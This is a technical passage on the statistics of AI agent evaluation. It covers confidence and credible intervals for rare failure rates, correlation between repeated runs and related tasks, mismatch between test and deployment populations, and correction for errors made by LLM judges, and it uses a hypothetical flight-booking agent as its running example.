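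Some of the six statements are better evidence of confusion than others. A respondent could agree that we can be "95% confident" that the interval contains the true mean just by repeating a textbook phrase. The statement about a 95% probability is a better test. The headline figure of 2% counts only respondents who answered all six correctly, so it makes understanding look rarer than the results for any single statement would.

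In other experiments, many researchers believed that if a study were repeated, about 95% of the new sample means would fall inside the original 95% interval. In simulations, about 83% did. The same mistake is possible with failure counts. If the flight agent's true rate is 4% and the tester has reported 0.5% to 13.7%, a second batch of 50 trials has a 13% chance of no failures. The observed rate would then be 0%, which is outside her interval even though the interval contains the true rate.

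Intervals seem to prevent some errors. In one study in the review, 39% of Australian students took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% of those who saw an interval. Among published researchers who saw intervals, 95% of those who didn't mention significance in their interpretation recognised that two studies agreed, compared with 40% of those who did. But a study of 66 PhD students found sudden drops in confidence at the conventional significance threshold more often with intervals than with tests. Most participants in this literature were psychologists or health workers, so their results are only indirect evidence about people who read AI evaluations.

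### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than poor teaching. In their main example, a 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship. The submarine's rescue hatch is at its midpoint, and two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. The stretch between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position, because the bubbles rise from opposite sides of the hatch half the time.

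Suppose the bubbles surface half a metre apart. Only about 5% of pairs at that distance have the hatch between them. If the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, the hatch is certainly between them. The narrowest intervals therefore look the most precise but are the most likely to miss the hatch. Inverting the most powerful test gives an interval with the same defect, so a good test doesn't guarantee a sensible interval. Morey and colleagues conclude that researchers should report credible intervals, and use a confidence interval only if it matches a credible interval under some reasonable prior.

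Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, replies on behalf of frequentists by treating the confidence level as a forecast of whether the interval contains the true value. Lee scores the forecast by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the interval contains the value and 0 if it doesn't. In the submarine example, always stating that the interval contains the hatch gives an average penalty of 0.5, always forecasting 50% gives 0.25, and basing the forecast on the distance between the bubbles gives about 0.12. The last forecast needs no prior, because at each distance the interval has the same chance of containing the hatch wherever the hatch is. Lee advises using a feature of the data like this distance if there is one, and otherwise forecasting the stated confidence level.

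This advice doesn't fully apply to failure counts. After 0 failures in 50 trials, the exact interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, so the chance that it contains the true rate depends on that unknown rate. Lee's default also assumes the same coverage at every true value, but the exact interval's coverage changes with the failure rate. Before the test, a tester can say that her interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate, but once she has seen the count, she can't give a probability without a prior.

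The submarine objection is weaker here too. The submarine intervals go wrong because they misuse the distance between the bubbles, which shows how informative the pair is. With a fixed number of independent trials, the failure count contains all the information about the failure rate, so there is no second feature to misuse. The normal error bar has a similar defect, because its width is zero after a run with no failures, however short the run. The exact interval doesn't have this defect, and its limits are close to Bayesian ones. Perezgonzalez (2017) suggests more generally that the distinction may make little practical difference when the priors are uninformative.

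### Credible intervals and their priors

To give the probability that an agent's failure rate is in some range, the tester has to start with a prior. Beta distributions are convenient because the result is another beta distribution. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and k of n trials fail, multiplying prior by likelihood gives

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ × θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is proportional to Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

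So a and b work like failures and passes that the tester counted before the evaluation began. The uniform prior sets both to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets both to ½. After 50 trials without a failure, they give:

| Prior | Updated distribution | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound | Probability that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 51) | 1.9% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(½, 50½) | 1.0% | 3.8% | 69% |

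The exact one-sided bound is 5.8%, almost the same as the bound from the uniform prior. Bowyer and colleagues describe the exact interval as the credible interval with the uniform prior removed. More precisely, the exact upper limit keeps the prior's imaginary failure and drops its imaginary pass, and the lower limit does the reverse. The exact upper bound is therefore the same as a Bayesian bound from a slightly pessimistic prior.

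The last column gives the probability that the failure rate is below 1%, which a buyer with a 1% limit wants to know and no confidence interval provides. But this probability depends heavily on the prior. Statisticians use both of these priors to represent having little information, yet the uniform prior gives 40% and the Jeffreys prior gives 69%. Before any trials, the uniform prior puts a probability of only 1% on rates below 1%, and the Jeffreys prior puts 6% there. Rafi and Greenland say that frequentists reject Bayesian methods as a general foundation because of this kind of disagreement. The disagreement shrinks with more data, and after 300 clean trials the two probabilities are 95% and 99%.

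In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating language models with Bayesian estimates instead of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few runs. They propose ranking models by the mean of the updated distribution and reporting a credible interval with it. They ran eleven models 80 times on each problem in four sets of competition mathematics. On one set, their method reached the final order after about 44 runs on average and pass@k after about 70. On another, the averages were 27 and 49. The final order was their own method's ranking at 80 runs, which somewhat favours their method, but the method also did better in simulations with known success rates.

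With a uniform prior, the Bayesian ranking is provably identical to a ranking by average accuracy. A plain average would therefore have given the same improvement in ranking over pass@k, but the Bayesian method also provides the interval.

Their method also gives each question its own uniform prior, which strongly affects estimates of low failure rates. If the tester applied it to 50 bookings with one run each, it would add 50 imaginary failures and 50 imaginary passes. With 2 real failures, her estimated failure rate would be 52 in 150, or 35%. Even with 80 runs per booking, an observed rate of 4% would become 5.1%. The prior doesn't affect the ranking of models with the same number of runs, but the tester would need a different one to state how often a reliable agent fails.

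Hariri and colleagues suggest that results from an older version of a model could serve as the prior for a new one. Suppose the flight agent's previous version failed 4 of 100 trials, and the tester adds those results to a uniform prior. After 50 clean trials of the new version, the probability that its failure rate is below 1% is only 2%. Using the old results is reasonable if the versions are much alike, but unfair if the developer has just fixed the fault behind the four failures. Old results are more dangerous when they are better than the new ones. If the old version passed all 1,000 of its trials and the new one fails 2 of 50, the combined estimate is 0.3%, with an upper bound of 0.6%, which almost hides what looks like a serious regression. A tester who uses old results should also report the new ones separately.

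### Whether to report a single figure

A report could give only the interval, or put an estimate such as "4%" in front of it. One argument for leaving the estimate out is that a single figure doesn't show the number of trials. An observed rate of 4% could come from 2 failures in 50 trials or from 20 in 500, for which the exact interval is 2.5% to 6.1%. "No failures" could mean 0 in 10, with an upper limit of 30.8%, or 0 in 1,000, with an upper limit of 0.37%. This is a good objection to an estimate on its own, but not to "2 failures in 50 trials", which gives both the estimate and the sample size.

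A second argument is that readers anchor on the estimate and give too little weight to the rest of the range. Amrhein and Greenland (2022) argue in *Discuss practical importance of results based on interval estimates and p-value functions* that describing the interval helps prevent this. They picture the p-value curve as a stack of intervals, one for each confidence level, with the estimate at the top as the 0% interval. In their view, an estimate therefore deserves no confidence, although it is the value most compatible with the data. That is true if "confidence" means the chance that the estimate is exactly right, but few people use an estimate as if it were exact. They recommend discussing both limits along with the estimate, and Rafi and Greenland's model wording for the antidepressant study begins with the estimate of 61%.

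The claim about anchoring is plausible, but the studies described above don't settle it because they compared intervals with significance tests. Testing it would take an experiment in which some readers see only the interval and others also see the estimate. Readers can also anchor on the ends of an interval, and can easily turn "0.5% to 13.7%" into "it could fail 14% of the time". Without an estimate, they may also use the middle of the range, which here is 7.1%. The exact interval is lopsided around the estimate when failures are rare, so leaving out the 4% could give them a worse idea of the result than printing it.

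The strongest reason to put the interval first is that many decisions depend on the highest failure rate the test has not ruled out. Suppose a buyer needs a failure rate below 10% and is choosing between two agents. One failed 2 of 50 trials and the other failed 25 of 500. The first has the lower estimated failure rate, 4% against 5%. But its one-sided 95% upper bound is 12.1%, and the other's is 6.9%, so only the second has met the requirement. A table ranked by estimate would still list the first agent above the second.

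Other decisions need a single estimate. A company that expects 10,000 bookings and pays $100 to fix each failure would budget $40,000 at the observed failure rate of 4%, but $121,000 if it used the upper bound. For expected cost, the mean of a Bayesian distribution is arguably better than the observed rate, especially after a run with no failures, when the observed rate implies a budget of zero. For 2 failures in 50, that mean is 5.8% with the uniform prior and 4.9% with the Jeffreys prior.

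Pooling results requires the number of failures and the number of trials in each set. If the two sets of trials above came from two laboratories testing the same agent on the same pool of bookings, the combined result would be 27 failures in 550, with an upper bound of 6.7%. Without the counts, someone might average the two upper bounds and get 9.5%, which isn't a 95% bound on the agent's failure rate.

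The direct way to compare two systems is to compute an interval for the difference between their failure rates. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when the two systems' separate intervals overlap, a cautious rule that is stricter than it looks. For two 95% intervals of equal width to just touch, the estimates must be 2.77 standard errors of the difference apart. Under the paper's formula, this corresponds to about 99.7% confidence in the ranking, while 95% confidence requires only 1.645 standard errors. A developer who follows the overlap rule will therefore miss many real improvements, and one who treats overlap as proof that two versions are equally good will commit the fallacy of acceptance again.

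These uses favour reporting the count and the interval together, for example "2 failures in 50 trials; exact 95% interval 0.5% to 13.7%". Readers can use the count to calculate the 4% failure rate, compute another interval or apply a different prior. If there is room for only one percentage, the choice should depend on the decision, with the upper bound for an acceptance test and an estimate for a budget.

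## Repeated runs, related tasks and the population a rate refers to

Suppose the tester can run the flight agent 500 times. She could run it once on each of 500 bookings, or five times on each of 100. If the number of failures is the same, the binomial formula gives the same interval for both designs. But she usually learns less from five runs on one booking than from one run on each of five bookings, because an agent that mishandles a booking once will often mishandle it again.

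How much this matters depends on which failure rate is being estimated. The fixed-benchmark rate is the average failure rate on the tasks in the test, while the new-task rate is the average over the population those tasks came from. A developer who reruns the same 100 bookings on every new version can use the fixed-benchmark rate, but a buyer whose customers will make other bookings needs the new-task rate.

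### How much the count varies under each design

If the tester draws bookings at random and runs each one once, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution exactly, with the new-task rate as its probability, however much the bookings differ in difficulty.

Now suppose she keeps the same 50 bookings and imagines repeating the evaluation on them. Write pᵢ for the agent's failure rate on booking i and θ for the average of the 50 rates, which is the fixed-benchmark rate. One run on booking i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variances of independent runs add up, so

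Var(count) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = nθ(1 − θ) − Σ (pᵢ − θ)²

The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second is larger the more the bookings differ, so the count varies less than the binomial model implies. Say the agent fails 40% of the time on five of the bookings and never on the other 45. The average rate is 4%, the binomial variance is 1.92, and the actual variance is 1.2. If it always fails on two bookings and never on the rest, every evaluation gives exactly 2 failures and the variance is zero. (With fresh draws, the number of hard bookings in the sample would also vary, and that restores exactly the missing amount.)

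The exact interval is therefore wider than necessary for the fixed-benchmark rate, but it is still safe. When there are no failures, this follows because the chance of that result is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ, which is never larger than (1 − θ)ⁿ, since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. For other counts, Kuancheng Ye's *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* relies on a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1956. By that theorem, the binomial test is valid for fixed tasks as long as rejection starts at least one failure away from the expected count, which it does unless the candidate rate is extremely close to 0% or 100%. With only one run per booking, the tester can't use the smaller variance, because she can't tell a booking that always fails from one that fails 40% of the time.

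Repeated runs would tell her, but they also break the binomial model for new tasks. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between two runs on the same randomly drawn task. It is 0 if every task has the same failure rate and 1 if every task either always fails or never does. Take R runs on one task, each with variance θ(1 − θ). The variance of their total includes R such variances and also R(R − 1) covariances, each equal to ρθ(1 − θ). For N independently drawn tasks, that makes

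Var(observed rate) = θ(1 − θ)/(NR) × [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The interval has to widen by the square root of the design effect. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.75, the design effect is 4, so an interval for the failure rate on new tasks is half as wide as it should be if it treats all the runs as independent.

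For the fixed-benchmark rate, the same interval is too wide. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks is θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ), so the bracket becomes 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.75 the bracket is a quarter, so the interval is twice as wide as it should be.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as draws from a much larger unseen population, and warns against pooling several answers to one question as if they were independent draws from it. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran search agents up to 64 times per question. They found correlations between runs of the same question of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions need tools and several steps, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where the agent has to combine several documents. But for the error bar they still give the ordinary standard error with the total number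 of runs in the denominator, which treats 100 questions run four times and 10 questions run 40 times as equally informative. A later formula in the paper separates the variance between questions from the variance within them. If the first is five times the second, the standard error under this formula is 68% smaller for the 100-question design.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of success on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 each chance gets rounded to 0 or 1, so the variance between runs disappears but the variance between questions triples. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model, and the runs at temperature 0 were nearly identical. Counting runs instead of scenarios would have made the standard errors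 about 5.5 times too small.

### Sixteen models, 99 problems and five runs

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors on real results. They took the 100 most recent free problems on the programming site LeetCode and had 16 models write Python solutions, five times with each of two prompts. LeetCode's judge marked every solution. They excluded one problem because some requests for it got no response, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 runs. The summary figures below are for the more detailed prompt and leave out two models whose settings the researchers couldn't hold constant.

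An evaluator who pools the runs has 495 per model and might put a score interval around the pass rate. Zhou and colleagues compared the width of that interval with two others. For new problems, they used a two-level bootstrap, which resamples the problems and then the runs within each problem. For the fixed set, they used a normal interval based only on the variation within problems. Three of the models show the range:

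| Model | Pass rate | Intraclass correlation | Width for the fixed 99 problems, in points | Width from pooling 495 runs | Width for new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. The formulas above give similar factors, 1.99 and 1.98, at the median correlation of 0.744. Correlations were this high because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

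Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 data sets for each of three models with known success rates. The pooled interval, nominally 95%, contained the new-problem rate only 60% to 72% of the time and the fixed-set rate at least 99.6% of the time. The two-level bootstrap interval contained the new-problem rate about 95% of the time. The fixed-set interval contained the fixed-set rate 91% to 95% of the time, but the new-problem rate only 12% to 48% of the time.

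Running the same problems more often has limited value for the new-task rate. As R grows, the variance falls towards ρθ(1 − θ)/N and no further, so repetition can cut it by a factor of at most 1/ρ compared with single runs. For the median model this factor was 1.34, which means that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14%. For the most variable model it was 23%. If runs were the only cost, the best plan would be one run on as many problems as possible. New problems cost money too, and the researchers work out the best number of runs per problem as

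R = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new problem / cost of a run)

At the median correlations Zhou and colleagues measured, five runs per problem are optimal if a new problem costs about 73 times as much as a run. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because a tester can't estimate the correlation ρ from one run per problem. In their data, such a pilot estimated ρ to within about 0.1 on average.

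The effect on rankings was large. The researchers ranked the 16 models by pass rate and compared each model with the next one down, allowing for the shared problems. In 12 of the 15 pairs, they found no statistically significant difference at the 95% confidence level.

These correlations come from one benchmark at one temperature, for models that passed between 31% and 87% of their runs. They may be quite different for an agent that rarely fails. An agent that fails 1% of the time could have a correlation of 0, if it has a 1% chance of failing on every booking, or 1, if it always fails on the same one booking in a hundred. The bootstrap that worked well here would also give an interval of zero width after a test with no failures.

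### No failures in 500 runs

Say the tester draws 100 bookings at random, runs the agent five times on each, and sees no failures. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.60% if she treats the 500 runs as independent, but 2.95% if she counts each booking as one trial.

The 0.60% bound is valid for these particular 100 bookings, as long as the runs on each booking are independent of one another. The argument about geometric means holds for 500 runs as well as for 50.

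For new bookings, the guaranteed bound is 2.95%. Mark a booking as failed if any of its five runs fails. The 100 marks are independent, so the exact method applies to them, and the chance that a new booking fails at least once in five runs is at most 2.95%. The chance that it fails on a single run can't be higher than that. This bound holds whatever the correlation, but the four extra runs on each booking do nothing to lower it.

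To claim a lower bound, she has to assume something about how failures spread across bookings:

| Assumption about new bookings | Chance of 500 clean runs if the failure rate is 1% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely to fail (ρ = 0) | 0.7% | 0.60% |
| Failure rates follow a beta distribution, ρ = 0.5 | 10% | 1.31% |
| Some never fail, the others all fail at one common rate, ρ = 0.5 | 14% | 1.54% |
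| Each always fails or never does (ρ = 1) | 37% | 2.95% |

The two middle rows have the same correlation but different bounds. A common shortcut divides the number of runs by the design effect to get an "effective sample size", here 500/3 or about 167, and puts that into the zero-failure formula, which gives 1.78% for both. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) explains that the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the chance of seeing no failures depends on the whole distribution of failure rates. In its example, two sets of tasks have the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation, 0.1. As attempts multiply, the chance of at least one success on a task approaches 100% in one set and 53% in the other, but the shortcut predicts 65% for both. Kaur calls the shortcut a rough heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, as in the table's second row.

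The tester can't estimate ρ for that model from a run of passes alone. The usual estimate divides the variation between tasks by the total variation, and after 500 passes both are zero. Fitting a model doesn't help either, because whatever the correlation, a failure rate close enough to 0% makes 500 passes almost certain, so every correlation can fit the data perfectly. She needs failures to distinguish between correlations. Five failures on one booking would suggest a high correlation, while one failure on each of five bookings would suggest a low one. Until she sees failures, she has to take a value from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier version of the agent, or use 2.95%.

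Allowing for correlation between repeated runs can greatly raise the upper limit on a failure rate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports no visible reads of the poisoned entry in 141 successful trials of attacks on an agent's memory. Earlier drafts gave an upper limit of 2.65%. But the trials came from only nine configurations of the system, and the configuration determined the outcome of each trial. With effective sample sizes, the limit rises to 8.8% at a correlation of 0.1, 27.1% at 0.5 and 41.7% at 1. Counting the nine configurations equally gives 29.9%. The researchers withdrew 2.65% as a headline figure.

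When there are only a few failures, the tester also has to be clear about what is being counted. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate a rate per response from the card, because Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Misreporting the 4 prompts as 4 harmful responses in 1,640 would make the rate look five times lower.

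### Different tasks from the same source

Tasks can be related even if the tester runs each one only once. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes the same point about agents that operate software, whose tasks within one application share menus and navigation.

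Miller's answer was the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Group the questions by passage, write sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average, and calculate

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If questions on one passage tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On real results from Anthropic models, Miller found that it roughly tripled for DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. It grew by 88% for MGSM, a set of maths questions translated into several languages, and by 10% for RACE-H, another reading test. After a clean run every product is zero and so is the clustered standard error, so the method offers no help with the 500 clean bookings.

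The clustered correction also works poorly when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues tested it by simulating evaluations with grouped questions. They drew an overall success rate, gave each group its own rate scattered around it, and varied the amount of scatter between simulated evaluations. (Their settings imply a median intraclass correlation of about 0.6.) In small samples, the normal error bar and its clustered version both had coverage below the stated level. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group was accurate at every sample size, but the simulation drew its rates from that model's own priors, as in their earlier experiment on independent questions. The result still shows that the clustered correction fails with little data, but not how the Bayesian model would do for an agent that fails once in 200 bookings, where its answer would depend heavily on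 the prior for the correlation.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of grouping on real answers. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school arithmetic problems with many versions of each template. Qiu drew samples of 100 problems in different ways and compared each sample's score with the score on the whole pool. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.24 points with ten versions of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in the second case as in the first, and its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap's version of clustering, raised coverage only to 85%.

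The problem is worse on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time. When the tasks came from two repositories, an interval based on resampling repositories had coverage of 53%. When they all came from one, coverage was 0%, because there was no other repository to resample.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from other data, such as a pilot on different questions or the public results of other systems. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect then gave coverage of 93% to 98% for the concentrated designs. On SWE-bench Verified, ten earlier submissions were enough to predict, to within about 3%, how much spreading 40 tasks over two, four or eight repositories would change the standard deviation of a typical new system's score, though the repository's effect varied a good deal between submissions.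 For the flight agent, the tester could estimate ρ from other booking agents' results on the same tasks, even after a run with no failures, by assuming that the new agent's failures cluster in the same way.

### Modelling the difficulty of tasks

The NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, published as AI 800-3 in February 2026, uses the same two targets. Its "benchmark accuracy" corresponds to the fixed-benchmark rate and its "generalized accuracy" to the new-task rate. It analyzes results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, an interval calculated from question averages was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark's questions even when the evidence is too weak to show which would do better on similar questions.

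For generalized accuracy, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

and the difficulties follow a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. Because the model describes all the questions with a few numbers, it can produce narrower intervals than the plain averages, as it did on GPQA-Diamond. It can also separate inconsistency from difficulty. On average, a set of the models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. On the first they were more consistent from run to run, and differed more from question to question. In the terms used here, the first has the higher intraclass correlation,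 although the averages are the same.

The narrower intervals depend on the model being accurate, and NIST says they require extra assumptions, some of which an analyst can check. For an agent that rarely fails, the assumption that matters is the shape of the difficulty distribution far from its centre, where the few impossible bookings lie. A small test has almost no data there. If the test records no failures at all, the analyst has none from which to estimate the spread of difficulties.

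Ye instead assumes no shape for the distribution of success rates. The method, published in November 2026, is for fixed benchmarks with many runs per task, and it also works by inverting a test. Each candidate is a distribution of success rates across the tasks rather than a single rate, for example "a tenth of the tasks at 0% and the rest at 95%". For each number k, the candidate implies what share of tasks should have at least k successes, and how much that share should vary when the tasks stay fixed. The test rejects a candidate if any observed share is further from its expected value than a threshold set by Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray given its variance. The interval for any summary of the success rates runs from its lowest to its highest value among the candidates the test does not reject.

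This interval has at least 95% coverage for any number of tasks and runs and any true success rates. The guarantee covers all summaries at once, so an analyst can choose which one to report after seeing the data. A bootstrap that plugged in the observed success rates had coverage clearly below 95% in 41 of 135 simulated settings.

Using the fixed-task variance makes a large difference to each test. With 128 runs per task and success rates like those in a public collection of stored model answers, it was typically about 6% of the variance for redrawn tasks. Even so, the intervals are often wide. Ye compared them with those from AMARI, an approximate method that handles one summary at a time. On the stored answers, Ye's intervals were typically 41% wider than AMARI's with 32 runs per task and 29% wider with 128. Before the main comparisons, Ye wrote down a rule for when the paper could claim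 narrower intervals. The comparison with AMARI at 128 runs did not meet that rule, as the paper reports. With 30 tasks, the interval for roughly the share of problems a model could solve in 100 attempts was 32 to 39 percentage points wide.

The guarantee is therefore most useful to someone who has a large benchmark and cheap runs, and who cares about the exact tasks in that benchmark. It doesn't suit the flight agent's buyer. To cover new tasks, Ye has to add another margin, which makes the interval about twice as wide as AMARI's.

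Whichever method an evaluator uses, a sentence stating which uncertainty the interval covers can prevent most of the confusion. For example, *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), a paper on a new kind of reasoning model, reports scores from 16 runs per task and specifies that its intervals cover uncertainty from sampling on the fixed tasks but not from the choice of tasks.

### Tasks that do not represent deployment

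An interval for the new-task rate refers to the population the tester drew the tasks from, but many benchmarks don't come from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues took the latest problems on the site rather than a random sample, and they acknowledge that treating these as draws from a wider population is an idealisation. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the same warning about benchmarks in general, and adds that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

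Suppose the flight agent fails on 1% of domestic bookings and 10% of international ones. International trips make up a tenth of the tester's pool but half of the buyer's bookings, so the failure rate is 1.9% in the pool and 5.5% in use. If the tester knows the buyer's mix and has tested enough of both kinds, she can reweight her results to match it. If her pool contains no international trips, she can't correct for them by reweighting. She could assume that the agent fails on all of them, as Kläs and colleagues did for road signs outside their tested range, but because they are half of the buyer's bookings, the upper bound on the failure rate would be above 50%.

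Even a modest mismatch can shift a score. Some repositories in SWE-bench Verified contain far more tasks than others, and when Qiu picked repositories with equal probability, the average score changed by 3 to 4 points.

Kaur describes a worst case in which one kind of request hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A model could fail on every such request and still pass the whole test. So a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the two populations. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, prompts within the benchmarks averaged 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with real queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this is weaker evidence than it looks,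 because the real queries were mostly ordinary use and adversarial benchmarks are designed to resemble attacks. The relevant comparison would be with real attacks, but no large public collection of them exists.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. One of its examples is a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

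Engineers of automated vehicles deal with this by stating an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic for which a system is meant. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that every evaluation of a deployed AI system needs to include an equivalent in its claim. For the flight agent, this might be "single-passenger domestic bookings on three named airlines' websites". The buyer can then see that international trips fall outside it.

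Testing more bookings from the wrong mix makes the error harder to notice. With 50 bookings from the tester's pool and 1 failure, the exact interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, which happens to include the buyer's true rate of 5.5%. With 5,000 bookings and 95 failures, the interval runs from about 1.5% to 2.3% and excludes that rate.

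## When the pass-or-fail verdict is wrong

The flight agent's tester checks a database, so her verdicts are nearly always right. Many evaluations have no database to check, so a language model judges from the record of each trial whether the agent did what the user wanted, and some of its verdicts are wrong. The exact interval's guarantee then applies to the rate of fail verdicts rather than the agent's failure rate.

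### From verdicts to failures

A judge's detection rate, d, is the probability that it gives a fail verdict when the trial really failed. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it gives a fail verdict when the trial really passed. If θ is the failure rate, the rate of fail verdicts is

r = θd + (1 − θ)f

Suppose the agent fails 1% of the time, and the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The expected share of fail verdicts, r, is then 2.88%, with 0.9 percentage points from real failures and 1.98 from false alarms. More trials tend to bring the observed share closer to 2.88%, not to the true failure rate. With 288 fail verdicts in 10,000 trials, the exact interval runs from about 2.6% to 3.2%, far above the true rate of 1%.

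This judge is right about 98% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would be right 99% of the time. Fewer than a third of the first judge's fail verdicts are correct.

False alarms raise the measured failure rate and missed failures lower it. For this judge, the two cancel only when the true failure rate is 16.7%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that, and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 verdicts, the ordinary interval around the raw score had coverage close to zero at nearly all of the 21 accuracy levels tested.

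### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (r − f) / (d − f)

which requires d to be greater than f. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the judge above it gives (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 1%, as it should.

But the tester has to know the false-alarm rate, f, very accurately. If she believes it is 1.5%, her corrected failure rate is 1.6%. At 2.5% the corrected rate is 0.4%, and at 3% it is negative. An error in the detection rate matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% changes the corrected rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%. When failures are rarer than false alarms, the correction subtracts one small number from another of similar size, so a slight error in either can be larger than the difference between them.

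A run with no fail verdicts is easier to handle. False alarms can only increase r, so θ is at most r/d, whatever the false-alarm rate. After 300 trials without a fail verdict, the one-sided 95% upper bound on r is 1.0%. If the judge detects 60% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0%/0.6, or about 1.7%.

### When the judge's error rates are estimates

The 60% detection rate is usually estimated from a set of trials that people have marked by hand. If the judge caught 18 of 30 known failures, the exact interval for that rate runs from 40.6% to 77.3%.

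To carry both uncertainties forward, the tester can split her 5% allowance. She takes a 97.5% upper bound on the rate of fail verdicts, which is 1.22% after 300 clean trials, and a 97.5% lower bound on the detection rate, which is 40.6%. Dividing one by the other gives 3.0%. This bound can be too low only if at least one of its two ingredients is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5%. So the 1% that a tester would report if she trusted the judge completely becomes 1.7% if she knows the judge's detection rate and 3.0% if she has estimated it from 30 failures. (The 30 failures also have to resemble the ones that the agent would produce in the evaluation.)

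When there are fail verdicts and the tester wants an estimate as well as a bound, she needs the false-alarm rate too. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. With failure in place of their accuracy, it is

Var(θ̂) = [r(1 − r)/n + θ² × d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (d − f)²

where n is the number of trials that only the judge has marked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hand-marked failures and passes. Their interval also adds a few imaginary observations to each count, much as the Agresti–Coull interval does. In the simulation above, with 200 hand-marked answers, its coverage was close to 95% at every accuracy level.

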